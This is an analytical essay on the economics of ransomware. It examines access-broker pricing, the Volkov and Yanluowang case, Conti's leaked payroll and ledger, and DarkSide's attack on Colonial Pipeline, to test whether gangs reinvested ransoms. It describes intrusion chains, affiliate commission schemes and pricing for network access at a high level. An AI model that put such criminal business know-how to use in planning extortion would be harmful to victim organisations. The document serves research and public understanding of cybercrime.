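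The tactic spread because it was cheap and easy for rivals to see. An affiliate who controlled a network could already read its files, so the tactic only required storage, time to copy the files and a website. Maze tried it in public, where rivals could see the method and many of the results. Imitation explains why so many gangs followed within a year much better than reinvestment does, since a gang with no savings could have started within weeks.

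Gangs have since added other kinds of pressure, most of which take labour more than money. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that some gangs now contact a victim's employees and customers. Others read through the stolen files to make more specific threats.

### What brokers sell

Purchases from initial-access brokers seem to be better evidence of reinvestment, because they cost money and lead directly to attacks. A broker may sell a login for a company's remote-access system, a back door, or control over the whole network. The price depends on the company's size and how much the buyer can do once inside.

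Buying access saves the affiliate a lot of dull work. Someone who scans the internet or sends phishing emails will find many ways into tiny businesses or accounts with few rights. A broker has already sorted through these, so the affiliate can choose a company from a list and start moving through its network the same day. According to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*, brokers can make a living without locking files or negotiating with victims.

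The average price of network access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. In that report, Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI tools and the huge supply of logins taken by password-stealing malware. Chapman, in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, gives an average of about $671 for 2025.

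The average price makes useful access look cheaper than it is. Darkweb IQ describes much of the new supply as "operationally constrained", meaning a buyer can't do much with it, and says that tested access that gives control over a large company's network still sells at a premium. The glut is also hard to see in brokers' private offers, which numbered 646 in January 2025, 1,127 in June and 641 in December.

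Many attackers get in without buying access. Google Cloud reported that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, confirmed or suspected that attackers had exploited a software flaw in a third of the ransomware cases it handled in 2025. Chapman cites Mandiant's finding that 30% of cases started from an earlier break-in, up from 15% the year before. That category includes access sold by brokers and reflects their growing role.

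### Aleksei Volkov's terms

Court documents show that Aleksei Volkov, a broker from St Petersburg who was prosecuted in the United States, supplied the Yanluowang gang with access to networks between July 2021 and November 2022. The victims included banks, telecommunications providers and engineering firms in six US states, according to The Record's *Russian hacker who helped Yanluowang ransomware gang gets nearly 7-year prison sentence*.

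Prosecutors said Volkov charged a flat fee or a percentage of the ransom, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*. *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (Hollingworth, 2025) describes an arrangement in which he charged both $1,000 in bitcoin at the start and, generally, 15–20% of any ransom. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* gives the initial fee as up to $1,000.

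The gang demanded $24 million from seven American businesses, five of which paid nothing. The other two paid about $500,000 and $1 million, according to *Russian hacker admits helping Yanluowang ransomware infect companies* (Cluley, 2025), and Volkov's cuts were about $94,000 and $162,000. His cuts totaled about $256,000, or 16.5% of the $1.55 million collected. Seven initial fees of $1,000 would have added only $7,000, so nearly all of his income from these attacks depended on victims paying.

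Investigators traced the victims' bitcoin to accounts Volkov had opened with his own identity documents, and recovered chat logs about how to divide the money. Italian police arrested him in Rome in January 2024. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, and a court in Indiana sentenced him the following March to 81 months in prison. He also agreed to pay the victims at least $9.2 million, about six times what the gang had collected from them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*.

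Yanluowang needed very little money to get into these networks. Researchers date the start of its operations to August 2021, a month after Volkov began supplying access, so the gang had no earlier ransoms to spend. Its members may have had money from previous crimes, but at $1,000 per victim they wouldn't have needed it. The gang still demanded as much as $15 million. Some of the companies had to close temporarily, although nothing in the case suggests public harm on the scale of a hospital shutdown.

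### Whether broker payments predict attacks

Chainalysis found that days with unusually large payments to brokers tended to precede increases in ransoms and leak-site posts by roughly 30 days.

To get this result, Chainalysis took the days in 2025 when brokers' income was in the top quarter. It then added up how far, in the next 30 days, worldwide ransom payments and leak-site posts about American victims exceeded their averages for the year. Ransom payments climbed almost immediately, and leak-site posts climbed after a lull of about ten days.

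Chainalysis cautions that brokers buy from one another, so the $14 million it traced to them in 2025 includes some sales between brokers. It also notes that some of their customers are not in the ransomware business and that many ransomware attacks begin without a broker. In *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026), Jacqueline Koven, who leads the company's work on cyber threats, makes the fairly modest claim that payments to brokers "can signal attack preparation".

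A quarter of the year is about 91 days, so the 30-day windows overlap heavily and don't amount to 91 separate tests. The immediate rise in ransoms is also odd if the broker's sale caused it, because the buyer still has to take over the network and negotiate with the victim. Volkov's terms suggest that brokers may instead earn more because ransoms have risen, since a broker on commission gets paid when the victim pays. The delayed rise in leak-site posts fits better with a buyer purchasing access and then attacking.

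Even if payments to brokers always preceded attacks, that would test only part of the reinvestment explanation, by showing that buying access produces attacks. To show that gangs put their earnings back into attacking, researchers would need to check whether payments to brokers rise after large ransoms.

### Whether gangs lacked the money for access

That $14 million is about 1.7% of the year's $820 million in traced ransoms. The ratio isn't really a return on investment, because the buyers had other expenses and many of the ransoms came from attacks that involved no broker. Chainalysis nevertheless takes it as a sign of "a substantial return on investment".

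The true share is probably higher than 1.7%, since both totals are lower bounds and commissions may be hard to recognise on the ledger. If brokers on Volkov's terms had been involved in a tenth of the 2025 ransoms by value, they would have earned between $12 million and $16 million, which is about the whole traced amount. Either such deals are uncommon or many of them go untraced. In both cases, a poor gang could still afford access on commission, because the broker's cut comes out of the victim's payment and isn't due in advance.

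Flat fees are affordable as well. The median ransom in 2025 was $59,556, and an affiliate on 70% would keep about $41,700 of it. Five entries at that year's average price would cost about $3,400, so an affiliate could fail with four of them and still make a large profit. Premium access costs more, but even a price a hundred times the 2026 average would be around $44,000, less than one median ransom.

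Earlier figures also suggest that gangs didn't need to spend much on access to earn a lot. Chapman puts traced payments to brokers at around $1 million in 2020, a fourteenth of the 2025 figure. Yet ransoms were somewhat higher in 2020 than in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Better tracing probably accounts for some of the increase in payments to brokers.

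So a lack of money to buy access probably isn't what kept gangs away from large organisations, at least since 2020. The reinvestment explanation might still apply to the market as a whole, rather than to individual gangs. Affiliates' spending may have supported enough brokers for them to specialise, automate and undercut one another, and the resulting low prices would have helped newcomers who had never earned a ransom. Brokers' traced income has grown enough to give this some support. But password-stealing malware and AI tools serve many kinds of criminal, so access might have become cheap without ransomware's money.

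Network access is also among the cheaper things a gang can buy. Salaries cost much more, so Conti, which had a payroll, is a stricter test of whether income lets a gang build capacity that a poor gang can't.

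## Ryuk and Conti, and what one gang did with its income

Conti, which had a payroll, grew out of a bank-fraud business. According to CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, a Russia-based gang began spreading TrickBot, malicious software it used for financial fraud, in 2016. In August 2018 the gang started using infected computers inside large organisations to take over their networks and lock them with a ransomware program called Ryuk.

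### How Ryuk's crew chose its victims

TrickBot often arrived through Emotet, which a different gang ran. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2019) describes the sequence. A spam email infects one computer with Emotet, which downloads TrickBot. TrickBot collects passwords and maps the network, sometimes over a long period. The attackers use this information to judge how much the data is worth to its owner, and set the ransom accordingly. They then install Ryuk on the machines whose loss will cause the most disruption.

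Unlike CryptoLocker's gang, Ryuk's crew sorted its infections and set a separate ransom for each victim. CrowdStrike's *Big Game Hunting with Ryuk* traced the first 52 payments, which ranged from 1.7 to 99 bitcoins and totalled about $3.7 million, or $71,000 on average. According to Trend Micro's *What Is RYUK Ransomware?*, Ryuk accounted for three of the ten largest ransom demands of 2019, at $5.3 million, $9.9 million and $12.5 million.

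The ransomware itself was probably cheap. CrowdStrike found that the gang had adapted Ryuk from Hermes, a commodity program that sold on criminal forums for $300. The gang may have paid more, since that price bought a working copy and the gang must have had the source code. It prepared a separate version of Ryuk for each victim, with one key that could unlock that victim's whole network.

The gang also watched other ransomware groups. Its ransom notes closely resembled those of BitPaymer, another strain aimed at companies, though CrowdStrike couldn't tell whether the gang had copied the notes or the two groups shared information. In November 2018, the gang stopped putting bitcoin addresses in its notes a day after US prosecutors unsealed charges over cashing out SamSam's ransoms.

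Estimates of Ryuk's total income vary a lot. The FBI put it at more than $61 million. HYAS's *Inside Ryuk Crime (Crypto) Ledger & Asian Crypto Traders* estimated that the enterprise might be worth over $150 million. US prosecutors say that one core member, Karen Vardanyan, and his associates carried out more than 2,400 attacks and took at least $15 million in ransoms (Greig, 2026, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*). That is only about $6,000 per attack, so most probably earned nothing.

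Income from bank fraud presumably helped pay for TrickBot, which gave the gang its way into large organisations. In that sense, earlier crime financed the attacks on bigger targets. But the gang had built TrickBot to commit bank fraud, and no ransom money had helped pay for it.

### The move to Conti

The gang stopped using Ryuk in March 2020. CrowdStrike first saw the gang using a new program, Conti, in June, and Ryuk came back in September. By mid-October Conti had hit more than 120 networks, and the gang was changing its code almost every week.

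Security companies tried to break up TrickBot that autumn. On 21 and 22 September, infected machines received a configuration file that directed them to a control address that didn't work, which cut them off from the gang. CrowdStrike counted almost 10,000 downloads of the file, but TrickBot had infected more than a million machines. Its activity soon returned to normal. Emotet's operators began supplying it with new infections, and the gang made more use of BazarLoader, another program for getting into networks.

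Some of the attackers did not know that Ryuk and Conti had the same management. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti’s internal data* (2022) found that these attackers at first discussed Ryuk, Conti and Maze as separate projects. In October 2020 a senior member called Professor read a security company's analysis of a Ryuk attack and was evidently surprised to find in it a script he had written, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

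### The leaked chats and the ledger

In February 2022 Conti publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A Ukrainian researcher responded on 27 February by leaking the gang's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) draws mainly on 168,624 messages sent under 463 user names and dating back to June 2020.

The researchers extracted 666 bitcoin addresses from the leak and read the ten messages before and after each mention to work out what the address was for. Most belonged to people asking a manager for their salary or for repayment of expenses. As a check, three of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 posts, and their agreement scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

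Only five of the addresses had received ransoms, because Conti dealt with victims on a separate site. The researchers therefore traced the money backwards from the staff to its likely sources. They counted an address as a likely ransom payment if it met three conditions:

1. It had sent money, directly or through other addresses, to an address in the leak.
2. It had divided what it received between two wallets in an exact multiple of 5%, such as 20% and 80%.
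3. More than 99% of its money came from a reputable exchange or from one large, unidentified group of addresses that already appeared behind many known ransoms.

The second condition relies on how the gang split ransoms with its affiliates. Of 32 ransom addresses already linked to Conti, 17 showed such a split. The core group kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%. The rule found 75 more addresses, which had received $83.9 million.

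| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Conti ransoms found in the chats or already public | $20.5 million |
| Likely Conti ransoms | $57.4 million |
| Likely Ryuk ransoms | $26.5 million |
| **Total income** | **$104.4 million** |
| Salaries | $21.9 million |
| Payments to addresses used for both salaries and reimbursements | $5.4 million |
| Reimbursements | $3.8 million |
| **Total expenses** | **$31.2 million** |

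(The expenses add up to $31.1 million because of rounding.)

The rule misses every ransom that the gang didn't split, and these made up nearly half of the known Conti sample. It also misses ransoms from which no money reached anyone in the chats. The unidentified group of addresses is a bigger worry, since it supplied $64.8 million of the $83.9 million. Gray and colleagues think it may belong to a trading desk that a negotiator or incident-response firm used on behalf of many victims. If they are wrong, much of the income estimate is wrong too.

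The division between Ryuk and Conti is also rough. Addresses first used before March 2020 count as Ryuk's, and later ones as Conti's, even though Ryuk returned that September. The largest likely ransom, $9.5 million, arrived in March 2020, three months before CrowdStrike first saw Conti. The rule would normally assign it to Conti, but it more likely came from a Ryuk attack.

Gray and colleagues found that known Ryuk addresses had sent money to addresses in the Conti chats, and concluded that leftover Ryuk revenue had probably helped to fund Conti. This is good evidence that ransoms from one operation paid for the next, but it doesn't show how much of the $26.5 million went into Conti. The same managers apparently ran both, so the payments may have been more like a company paying its staff through a change of brand than an investment in a new venture.

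### What the payroll bought

A manager called Mango sent the gang's leader, Stern, a monthly salary budget for the teams Mango oversaw. The budget covered about 81 people, who were only part of the organisation.

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
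| Intelligence on targets | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| **Total** | **81** | **$146,294** | **$1,806** |

Conti's reverse engineers took software apart to learn how it worked, and their job was to find and exploit new flaws in widely used products. In July 2021, Stern told them to start on Windows 11 before Microsoft released it. Their work came closest to creating a new capability, but they earned less on average than the main team.

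Much of the other work was maintenance. A manager called Bentley told a new recruit that Microsoft updated its antivirus software about every four hours and the gang had to retest its programs each time. Staff complained about the hours and often quit, so some of the recruiting only replaced those who had left.

The gang did expand. Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July, and in May Stern had asked for 100 more programmers. At the average salary in Mango's budget, 100 recruits would have cost about $2.2 million a year. Chainalysis traced at least $180 million in ransoms to Conti for 2021, so their salaries would have taken little more than 1% of that.

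Conti also spent money to choose and pressure victims. It paid for services that identify who is behind an internet address, so staff could pick out the corporate networks among tens of thousands of hacked computers, according to another article in the series by Krebs on Security (2022). In October 2021 an employee asked for subscriptions to two business databases that list companies' earnings, insurance and executives. Separately, the human resources department spent thousands of dollars a month on access to job-hunting sites.

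Yet the gang regularly failed to pay small bills, and at this stage better administration would have helped Conti more than another million dollars. In November 2021 an employee had to ask for $960 to renew servers and other services. A year earlier the gang had forgotten to pay for a web domain and probably lost control of infected computers as a result.

### How much Conti reinvested

The identified expenses of $31.2 million are 40% of Conti's own identified ransoms of $77.9 million. That percentage would measure reinvestment only if the core group kept every ransom, the accounts were complete and every expense added to the gang's capacity.

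Affiliates took a share of all $57.4 million in likely Conti ransoms, because the tracing rule accepted only split payments. If the core group kept its usual 20%, it received $11.5 million of that. If it also kept all of the other $20.5 million, which is a generous assumption, its income was $32 million, and the expenses would have used up 98% of it. With a 40% cut, expenses would have been 72% of income, and with a 5% cut, the gang would have spent a third more than it received.

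The missing income matters because a gang that spent nearly everything it received would have had little profit to reinvest. The US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) cites an FBI estimate that victims had paid Conti more than $150 million by January 2022. The estimate covers almost the same period as the chats and is nearly twice what Gray and colleagues could identify. Stern also had other income. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis found payments to him from the wallets of several ransomware programs, and CoinDesk's *Russian Cybercrime Gang Trickbot Sanctioned by US, UK* (2023) gives Chainalysis's total for the wider TrickBot group as at least $724 million.

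The expenses are also incomplete, since managers could arrange payments elsewhere and the gang seems to have contracted out much of its spamming. But the salary total may overstate staff costs. If Mango's budget had stayed the same for the 20 months of chats, it would have totalled $2.9 million, or 13% of the $21.9 million labelled as salaries. Other teams must account for some of the difference, but some of it was probably profit, because a single senior member, Tramp, received $1.2 million at addresses he appeared to own. The security company BreachQuest used the same leak to reach a much lower figure, about $6 million in a year for salaries, tools and services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year* (2022). That is 3% of Chainalysis's $180 million.

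Wages for current work also shouldn't count as investment. Paying someone to retest the same malware every four hours keeps the business running without making it more capable. The reverse engineers, researchers, intelligence staff and new team accounted for a third of Mango's budget. Applying that proportion to all expenses gives an estimate of about $10.4 million for investment. The estimate is crude because some programmers on the main team were building new features and the intelligence staff mostly served attacks already under way.

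| Income used as the base | Amount | If all expenses count | If a third count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti's and Ryuk's identified ransoms | $104.4 million | 30% | 10% |
| Conti's identified ransoms | $77.9 million | 40% | 13% |
| The FBI's minimum for Conti | $150 million | 21% | 7% |
| The core's cut of Conti's identified ransoms | $32 million | 98% | 33% |
| The core's cut if the FBI's minimum is right | $62 million | 51% | 17% |

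The last row assumes that the core kept the same share of unidentified ransoms as of identified ones. The core's cut is a better base for measuring reinvestment than total ransoms, because the core controlled only its own money. A reasonable guess is that it put about a quarter of its income into new capacity, or around a tenth of what victims paid. Both figures are rough, but together they make it unlikely that Conti reinvested most of its ransoms.

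Little of the surplus seems to have stayed in a common fund. The Intercept (2022) reported that, around the time of the invasion, staff learned from an internal notice that the boss had apparently decided to lie low, that there wasn't enough money for everyone's salary and that they should take two or three months off. Conti had just had its best year, so its leaders had presumably kept the profits.

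### Conti's end and its successors

Conti stopped receiving ransoms after it sided with Russia and its chats leaked. The security company AdvIntel said the gang had received no payments since February 2022, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Conti ransomware group shuts down operation, but doesn’t go out of business*. Victims may have worried that paying a gang openly aligned with Russia would break sanctions.

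The gang kept attacking anyway. In April it hit the government of Costa Rica, which declared a state of emergency and did not pay the $20 million Conti demanded. AdvIntel thought the attack was partly a performance to distract from the leaders' preparations to drop the Conti name. In May, Conti took down its negotiation site and much of its other infrastructure, according to The Record's *Notorious cybercrime gang Conti 'shuts down'*.

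The central payroll, the brand and some expensive tools disappeared. BushidoToken's *The Continuity of Conti* (2022) notes that TrickBot and BazarLoader had stopped spreading, but Conti's members carried on under names including Quantum, Royal and Black Basta. According to SecurityWeek, AdvIntel described the new arrangement as a looser network whose members remained loyal to one another and to Conti's leaders. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future was less sure that the groups would really be independent, because that would mean less money for the leaders.

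At least one Conti developer, Oleksii Lytvynenko, who also broke into networks, stayed in ransomware until his arrest. An American court sentenced him to four years in prison in September 2026.

The blockchain analysis company Elliptic and the insurer Corvus traced at least $107 million in ransoms from more than 90 victims to Black Basta between early 2022 and late 2023, The Record reported. The average ransom was $1.2 million, although Elliptic warned that some of these payments might have come from Conti attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Elliptic and Corvus also traced bitcoin worth several million dollars from Conti-linked wallets to wallets associated with Black Basta's operator. The money could have been start-up capital or just a former Conti member's savings.

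Until August 2023, Black Basta launched most of its attacks through Qakbot, a botnet whose owners typically took 10% of the ransom, according to Tech Monitor. Black Basta's operator took 14%. Conti had employed dozens of people to run its infection network around the clock, but Black Basta, its successor, got a similar service on commission and didn't need to rebuild TrickBot. This made Black Basta dependent on Qakbot, and its attacks fell markedly after police broke up the botnet.

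### Whether the spending led to bigger targets

The Conti case supports the second of the four links in the reinvestment explanation, that the surplus goes back into the business, more strongly than it supports the other three. The evidence is more direct than in any earlier case: the chats record managers hiring people, paying for research and buying tools, and the ledger connects old Ryuk ransoms to Conti's staff.

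Some evidence supports the third link, that the money buys capacity the gang lacked. Conti spent months and $60,000 getting a valid licence for Cobalt Strike, whose maker sells only to vetted customers. Half of the money went to a legitimate company for secretly buying the licence on the gang's behalf. But other gangs often used stolen copies, and $60,000 was less than the average of Ryuk's first 52 ransoms, so a much poorer gang could have afforded the same thing.

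The last link in this explanation is weak. Conti's attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 fits, because the gang was then rich and still hiring. But Ryuk's operators had already hit public health organisations and city governments by October 2019, before Conti existed, and were by then demanding millions of dollars, and Conti attacked Costa Rica after the ransoms had stopped.

British figures also give no sign that the larger payroll led to richer victims. The UK government's *UK cracks down on ransomware actors* attributes about £17 million in ransoms to 45 British victims of Ryuk and about £10 million to 104 victims of Conti. That is roughly £378,000 per Ryuk victim and £96,000 per Conti victim, or about a quarter as much. A few large payments could distort averages from such small groups, and the National Crime Agency's *Ransomware criminals sanctioned in joint UK US crackdown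 on international cyber crime* says the true impact was probably much higher.

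## DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Conti kept dozens of people on salary, but DarkSide, whose software locked Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, relied on affiliates. The percentage of each ransom that affiliates kept rose with the size of the ransom.

DarkSide's developers announced their software in a press release on 10 August 2020. Three days earlier, according to Zero Day's *Anatomy of a $2 Million Darkside Ransomware Breach*, it had locked about 5,000 computers at an American holding company, which paid $2 million. The attackers got in with a phishing email and used passwords that the company's administrators shared and reused. Stephen Boyce, who led the investigation, saw nothing sophisticated in the attack. The developers claimed previous experience, and the security firm Flashpoint thinks, with moderate confidence, that some of them came from REvil, so they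 may have had savings, but nothing about this break-in required much money.

That November the developers began recruiting affiliates on two Russian-language forums. They deposited 23 bitcoins on one of them, XSS, as REvil had done with 99 two months before. Krebs on Security (2021) published a translation of a later advertisement, which asked for Russian speakers whose ransoms averaged at least $500,000. Affiliates who switched from a rival service would keep 90% of their first two ransoms. The developers also boasted that their new version locked files about twice as fast as the first. That is an improvement, but it only helps an attacker already inside the network.

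Krebs on Security (2021) reported that by April 2021 DarkSide had added a service for phoning victims to pressure them and another for flooding their websites with traffic. It offered to tip off investors who wanted to bet against a victim's shares before the attack became public. It was also recruiting more people who could use one hacked computer to take control of a whole network. So the operators did reinvest in the business, but apart from the recruiting, they mostly added ways to pressure victims whom an affiliate had already reached.

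Elliptic traced just over $90 million in ransoms to DarkSide between October 2020 and May 2021. The money came from 47 wallets, an average of $1.9 million each, according to The Record's *Darkside gang estimated to have made over $90 million from ransomware attacks*. Only 17.2% of it went to DarkSide's developers, HotHardware's *Hacker Group DarkSide Has Raked In Over $90 Million* reports. That is about $15.5 million, against $74.5 million for the affiliates. (The public dataset that Oosthoek and colleagues used contains just three DarkSide addresses and $9.1 million, a tenth of Elliptic's total.)

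The Record also reports that 47 of 99 known victims paid, a rate of about 47%. The true rate is lower if other victims refused to pay and never became known.

### A commission that fell as ransoms grew

DarkSide took 25% of a ransom under $500,000 and 10% of one over $5 million, according to Mandiant figures that Zero Day quotes. Affiliates could instead choose a flat rate of 20%.

Under DarkSide's sliding scale, an affiliate who extorted $400,000 from a small company would keep $300,000. DarkSide attackers demanded $30 million from a company with annual revenue of $15 billion and threatened to double the price. They dropped to $12 million when the company offered $4.75 million, and in January 2021 it paid $11 million. At the top rate, the affiliate would keep $9.9 million of that. The larger ransom is 27.5 times the smaller one, but the affiliate would earn 33 times as much from it and DarkSide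 only 11 times as much.

Most of the affiliate's extra income comes from the size of the ransom. If DarkSide had taken 25% of everything, the affiliate would still have made $8.25 million from the large company. The sliding commission scale adds another $1.65 million. Its main purpose was probably to stop skilled affiliates from taking their best victims to a competitor. As with REvil's commissions, affiliates had a strong reason to look for bigger victims whether or not anyone reinvested any of the money.

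The advertisement also barred affiliates from attacking hospitals, care homes, funeral services, schools, public agencies and charities, but not energy companies. Zero Day suggests that DarkSide chose the exempt organizations because they can't pay large ransoms.

### The attack on Colonial

Colonial's pipeline runs from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries nearly half of the fuel that the US east coast consumes. The attackers entered the company's network through an old account on its virtual private network (VPN), which allows remote access. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators on 8 June that the account should no longer have been in use and that it required only a password, without a second check such as a code from a separate device (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). The password was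 complicated, and investigators had not yet worked out how the attackers got it.

The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, according to Gary Peters, the committee's chairman. They then locked computers on the office network. An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, and a control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles by 6:10, according to the timeline in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021).

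Colonial's own staff shut down the pipeline. They didn't know how far the malware had spread, and they wanted to keep it off the separate network that controls pipeline operations. A month later, Mandiant, which Colonial had hired to investigate, had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers ever reached that network.

Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and the next day the company paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. Colonial turned out to have good backups, but checking them took days, and Blount wanted every available way to restart quickly. The attackers' unlocking tool worked, though not perfectly. In the week of the hearing, Colonial was still bringing seven of its finance systems back online.

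The whole pipeline had stopped only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium. This time Colonial did not begin returning all the lines to service until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Drivers panic-bought petrol, many filling stations ran dry, and prices rose. Blount told senators about people filling garbage bags with petrol and fighting in the queues. The federal agency that regulates trucking declared an emergency in 18 states to help with the shortages, according to Trend Micro's *What We Know About the DarkSide Ransomware and the US Pipeline Attack* (2021).

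On 7 June the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* that the government had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins. Investigators had followed the ransom through the public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key. Krebs on Security (2021) noted that the department didn't explain how the FBI had obtained the key. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the recovered coins were 85% of the ransom, which Elliptic believes was the affiliate's entire share. Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply since the payment, so the coins were worth only about half of what Colonial had paid for them in dollars.

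### What the attackers intended

Flashpoint concluded that the attackers did not mean to damage national infrastructure and had simply found a company that could afford a large ransom. DarkSide's operators wrote, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check each future victim before an affiliate locked its files. The gang had just attracted the US government's attention and would have written this whether or not it was true, but the rest of the evidence supports Flashpoint's conclusion.

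DarkSide also attacked Brenntag, a German chemical distributor, at about the same time. Wolfram (2021) searched the bitcoin ledger for Brenntag's ransom and found a payment of 78.29 bitcoins on 11 May, slightly more than Colonial had paid three days earlier. The Colonial attack emptied filling stations across several states, yet it earned DarkSide no more than the attack on Brenntag. DarkSide could have exploited the fuel shortage by holding out for more as the queues grew, but it settled within two days.

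The Colonial attack counts as escalation because it harmed millions of people, but it is weak evidence for the reinvestment explanation. DarkSide certainly had surplus money, but there is no sign that it had previously tried and failed to attack a pipeline, or that it spent ransom money to gain access. The affiliate may have bought the password from a broker, but much poorer criminals could have afforded one too.

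The attack was so harmful because Colonial carried a large share of the fuel supply and decided to shut down. If the same affiliate had used the same methods on an insurance company of similar size, few people outside the company would have cared.

### How governments and criminals reacted

President Biden said within days that the attackers probably lived in Russia, but that he did not believe the Russian government was involved. He also said Washington was talking to Moscow about taking action against such gangs. Heimdal Security's *Darkside Ransomware Operations Shut Down* quotes the remarks.

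On 13 May DarkSide told its affiliates that it was closing because of pressure from the US. According to Flashpoint, its operators claimed that they had lost access to their servers and that someone had moved their money and their clients' to an unknown address. They said they would give affiliates the decryption tools for victims who had not yet paid, so that the affiliates could continue the extortion on their own. They also agreed to settle debts from the deposit on XSS. *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021) reported that someone filed the first claim a day later. The claimant had broken into a company that paid the ransom and was owed 80% of it, but had received nothing.

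XSS banned ransomware advertising on the day DarkSide closed. Exploit, the forum where GandCrab had recruited, followed on 14 May, explaining that ransomware attracted too much attention. A third large forum did the same. The gangs REvil and Avaddon then stopped advertising and said they would work only with existing affiliates and people who came recommended, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*. They already had plenty of affiliates, so they could manage without advertising, but the bans would have made recruiting much harder for a new gang.

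Both gangs also promised not to attack healthcare, education or government in any country. REvil also required affiliates to get approval for each victim (Krebs on Security, 2021). Money laundering became harder for a while. BitMix, a mixer used by DarkSide, REvil and Avaddon, apparently stopped working that week, according to the security firm Intel 471, cited in Krebs on Security's *DarkSide Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021).

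DarkSide's closure changed less than it seemed. SecurityWeek reported that the security company FireEye could not confirm the operators' story and warned that it might be an exit scam, in which operators disappear with their partners' money. Mandiant's *Smoking Out a DARKSIDE Affiliate's Supply Chain Software Compromise* (2021) describes a new intrusion that one of DarkSide's affiliates began on 18 May. Mandiant believes such affiliates can work for several ransomware services and switch between them at will. CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* reports new infrastructure for other tools belonging to the group behind DarkSide.

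That summer a service called BlackMatter appeared, and TechNadu's *The US Offers Rewards of $10 and $5 Million* reports that it was commonly believed to be DarkSide under a new name. BlackMatter announced in November 2021 that it was shutting down, and blamed pressure from the authorities. Around the same time, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders, according to SiliconANGLE's *$10M reward offered to track down the DarkSide ransomware gang*.

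At their summit in Geneva in June 2021, Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that attackers should leave alone. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had detained 14 alleged members of REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial.

Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and its cooperation with the United States collapsed. The Russian prosecutions went ahead on narrower charges, mainly over stolen payment-card data. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court sentenced four others to five years each but released them immediately because they had already spent that time in detention.

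### What Russia's tolerance amounted to

Tolerance here meant that the Russian state left ransomware gangs alone while they attacked people abroad. DarkSide behaved as if it had such an understanding. It forbade affiliates to attack computers in Georgia, Ukraine, or the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Its software checked a computer's language settings and would not lock one that seemed to belong to someone in the region. Rob Portman, the senior Republican at the Senate hearing, said that such criminals often had "at least the tacit acceptance" of the governments where they lived.

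The January 2022 arrests are better evidence. REvil had been recruiting openly for years, and the FSB found 14 suspects within months of the Geneva summit, so Russia could probably have acted much earlier and chose not to. The arrests also came when Washington was making ransomware a diplomatic problem, and enforcement faded once the two governments stopped cooperating.

None of this shows that the state directed the gangs or shared their income. A criminal who fears the local police has good reason to avoid local victims, even without a promise of protection. DarkSide also turned away applicants who worked for intelligence agencies, which would be strange if it saw Russian agencies as patrons, though it may have had foreign agents in mind. An American senator's view of Russian motives is an opinion, even if it is well informed.

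The Russian government's tolerance helps explain why DarkSide was still operating in May 2021, though not why its victims were so large. It may also explain why the forums and operators reacted so nervously to American pressure. If that tolerance was informal, nobody could be sure how much trouble with Washington it would survive.

### One affiliate's gain and the trade's loss

The affiliate who attacked Colonial stood to keep about $3.7 million, and DarkSide's developers about $660,000. Elliptic's figures suggest the developers had been making roughly $2 million a month. Their share of the Colonial ransom was therefore worth about ten days' income, and the attack led them to give up the business, at least under the DarkSide name.

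Other ransomware criminals who had nothing to do with Colonial also lost money. Affiliates went unpaid, and gangs lost the forums where they recruited. The attacker had little reason to consider this beforehand, because an affiliate keeps most of the ransom but bears only a small part of the backlash. The FBI eventually seized this affiliate's share, but few ransomware attackers lose their money that way, and the affiliate could hardly have expected it.

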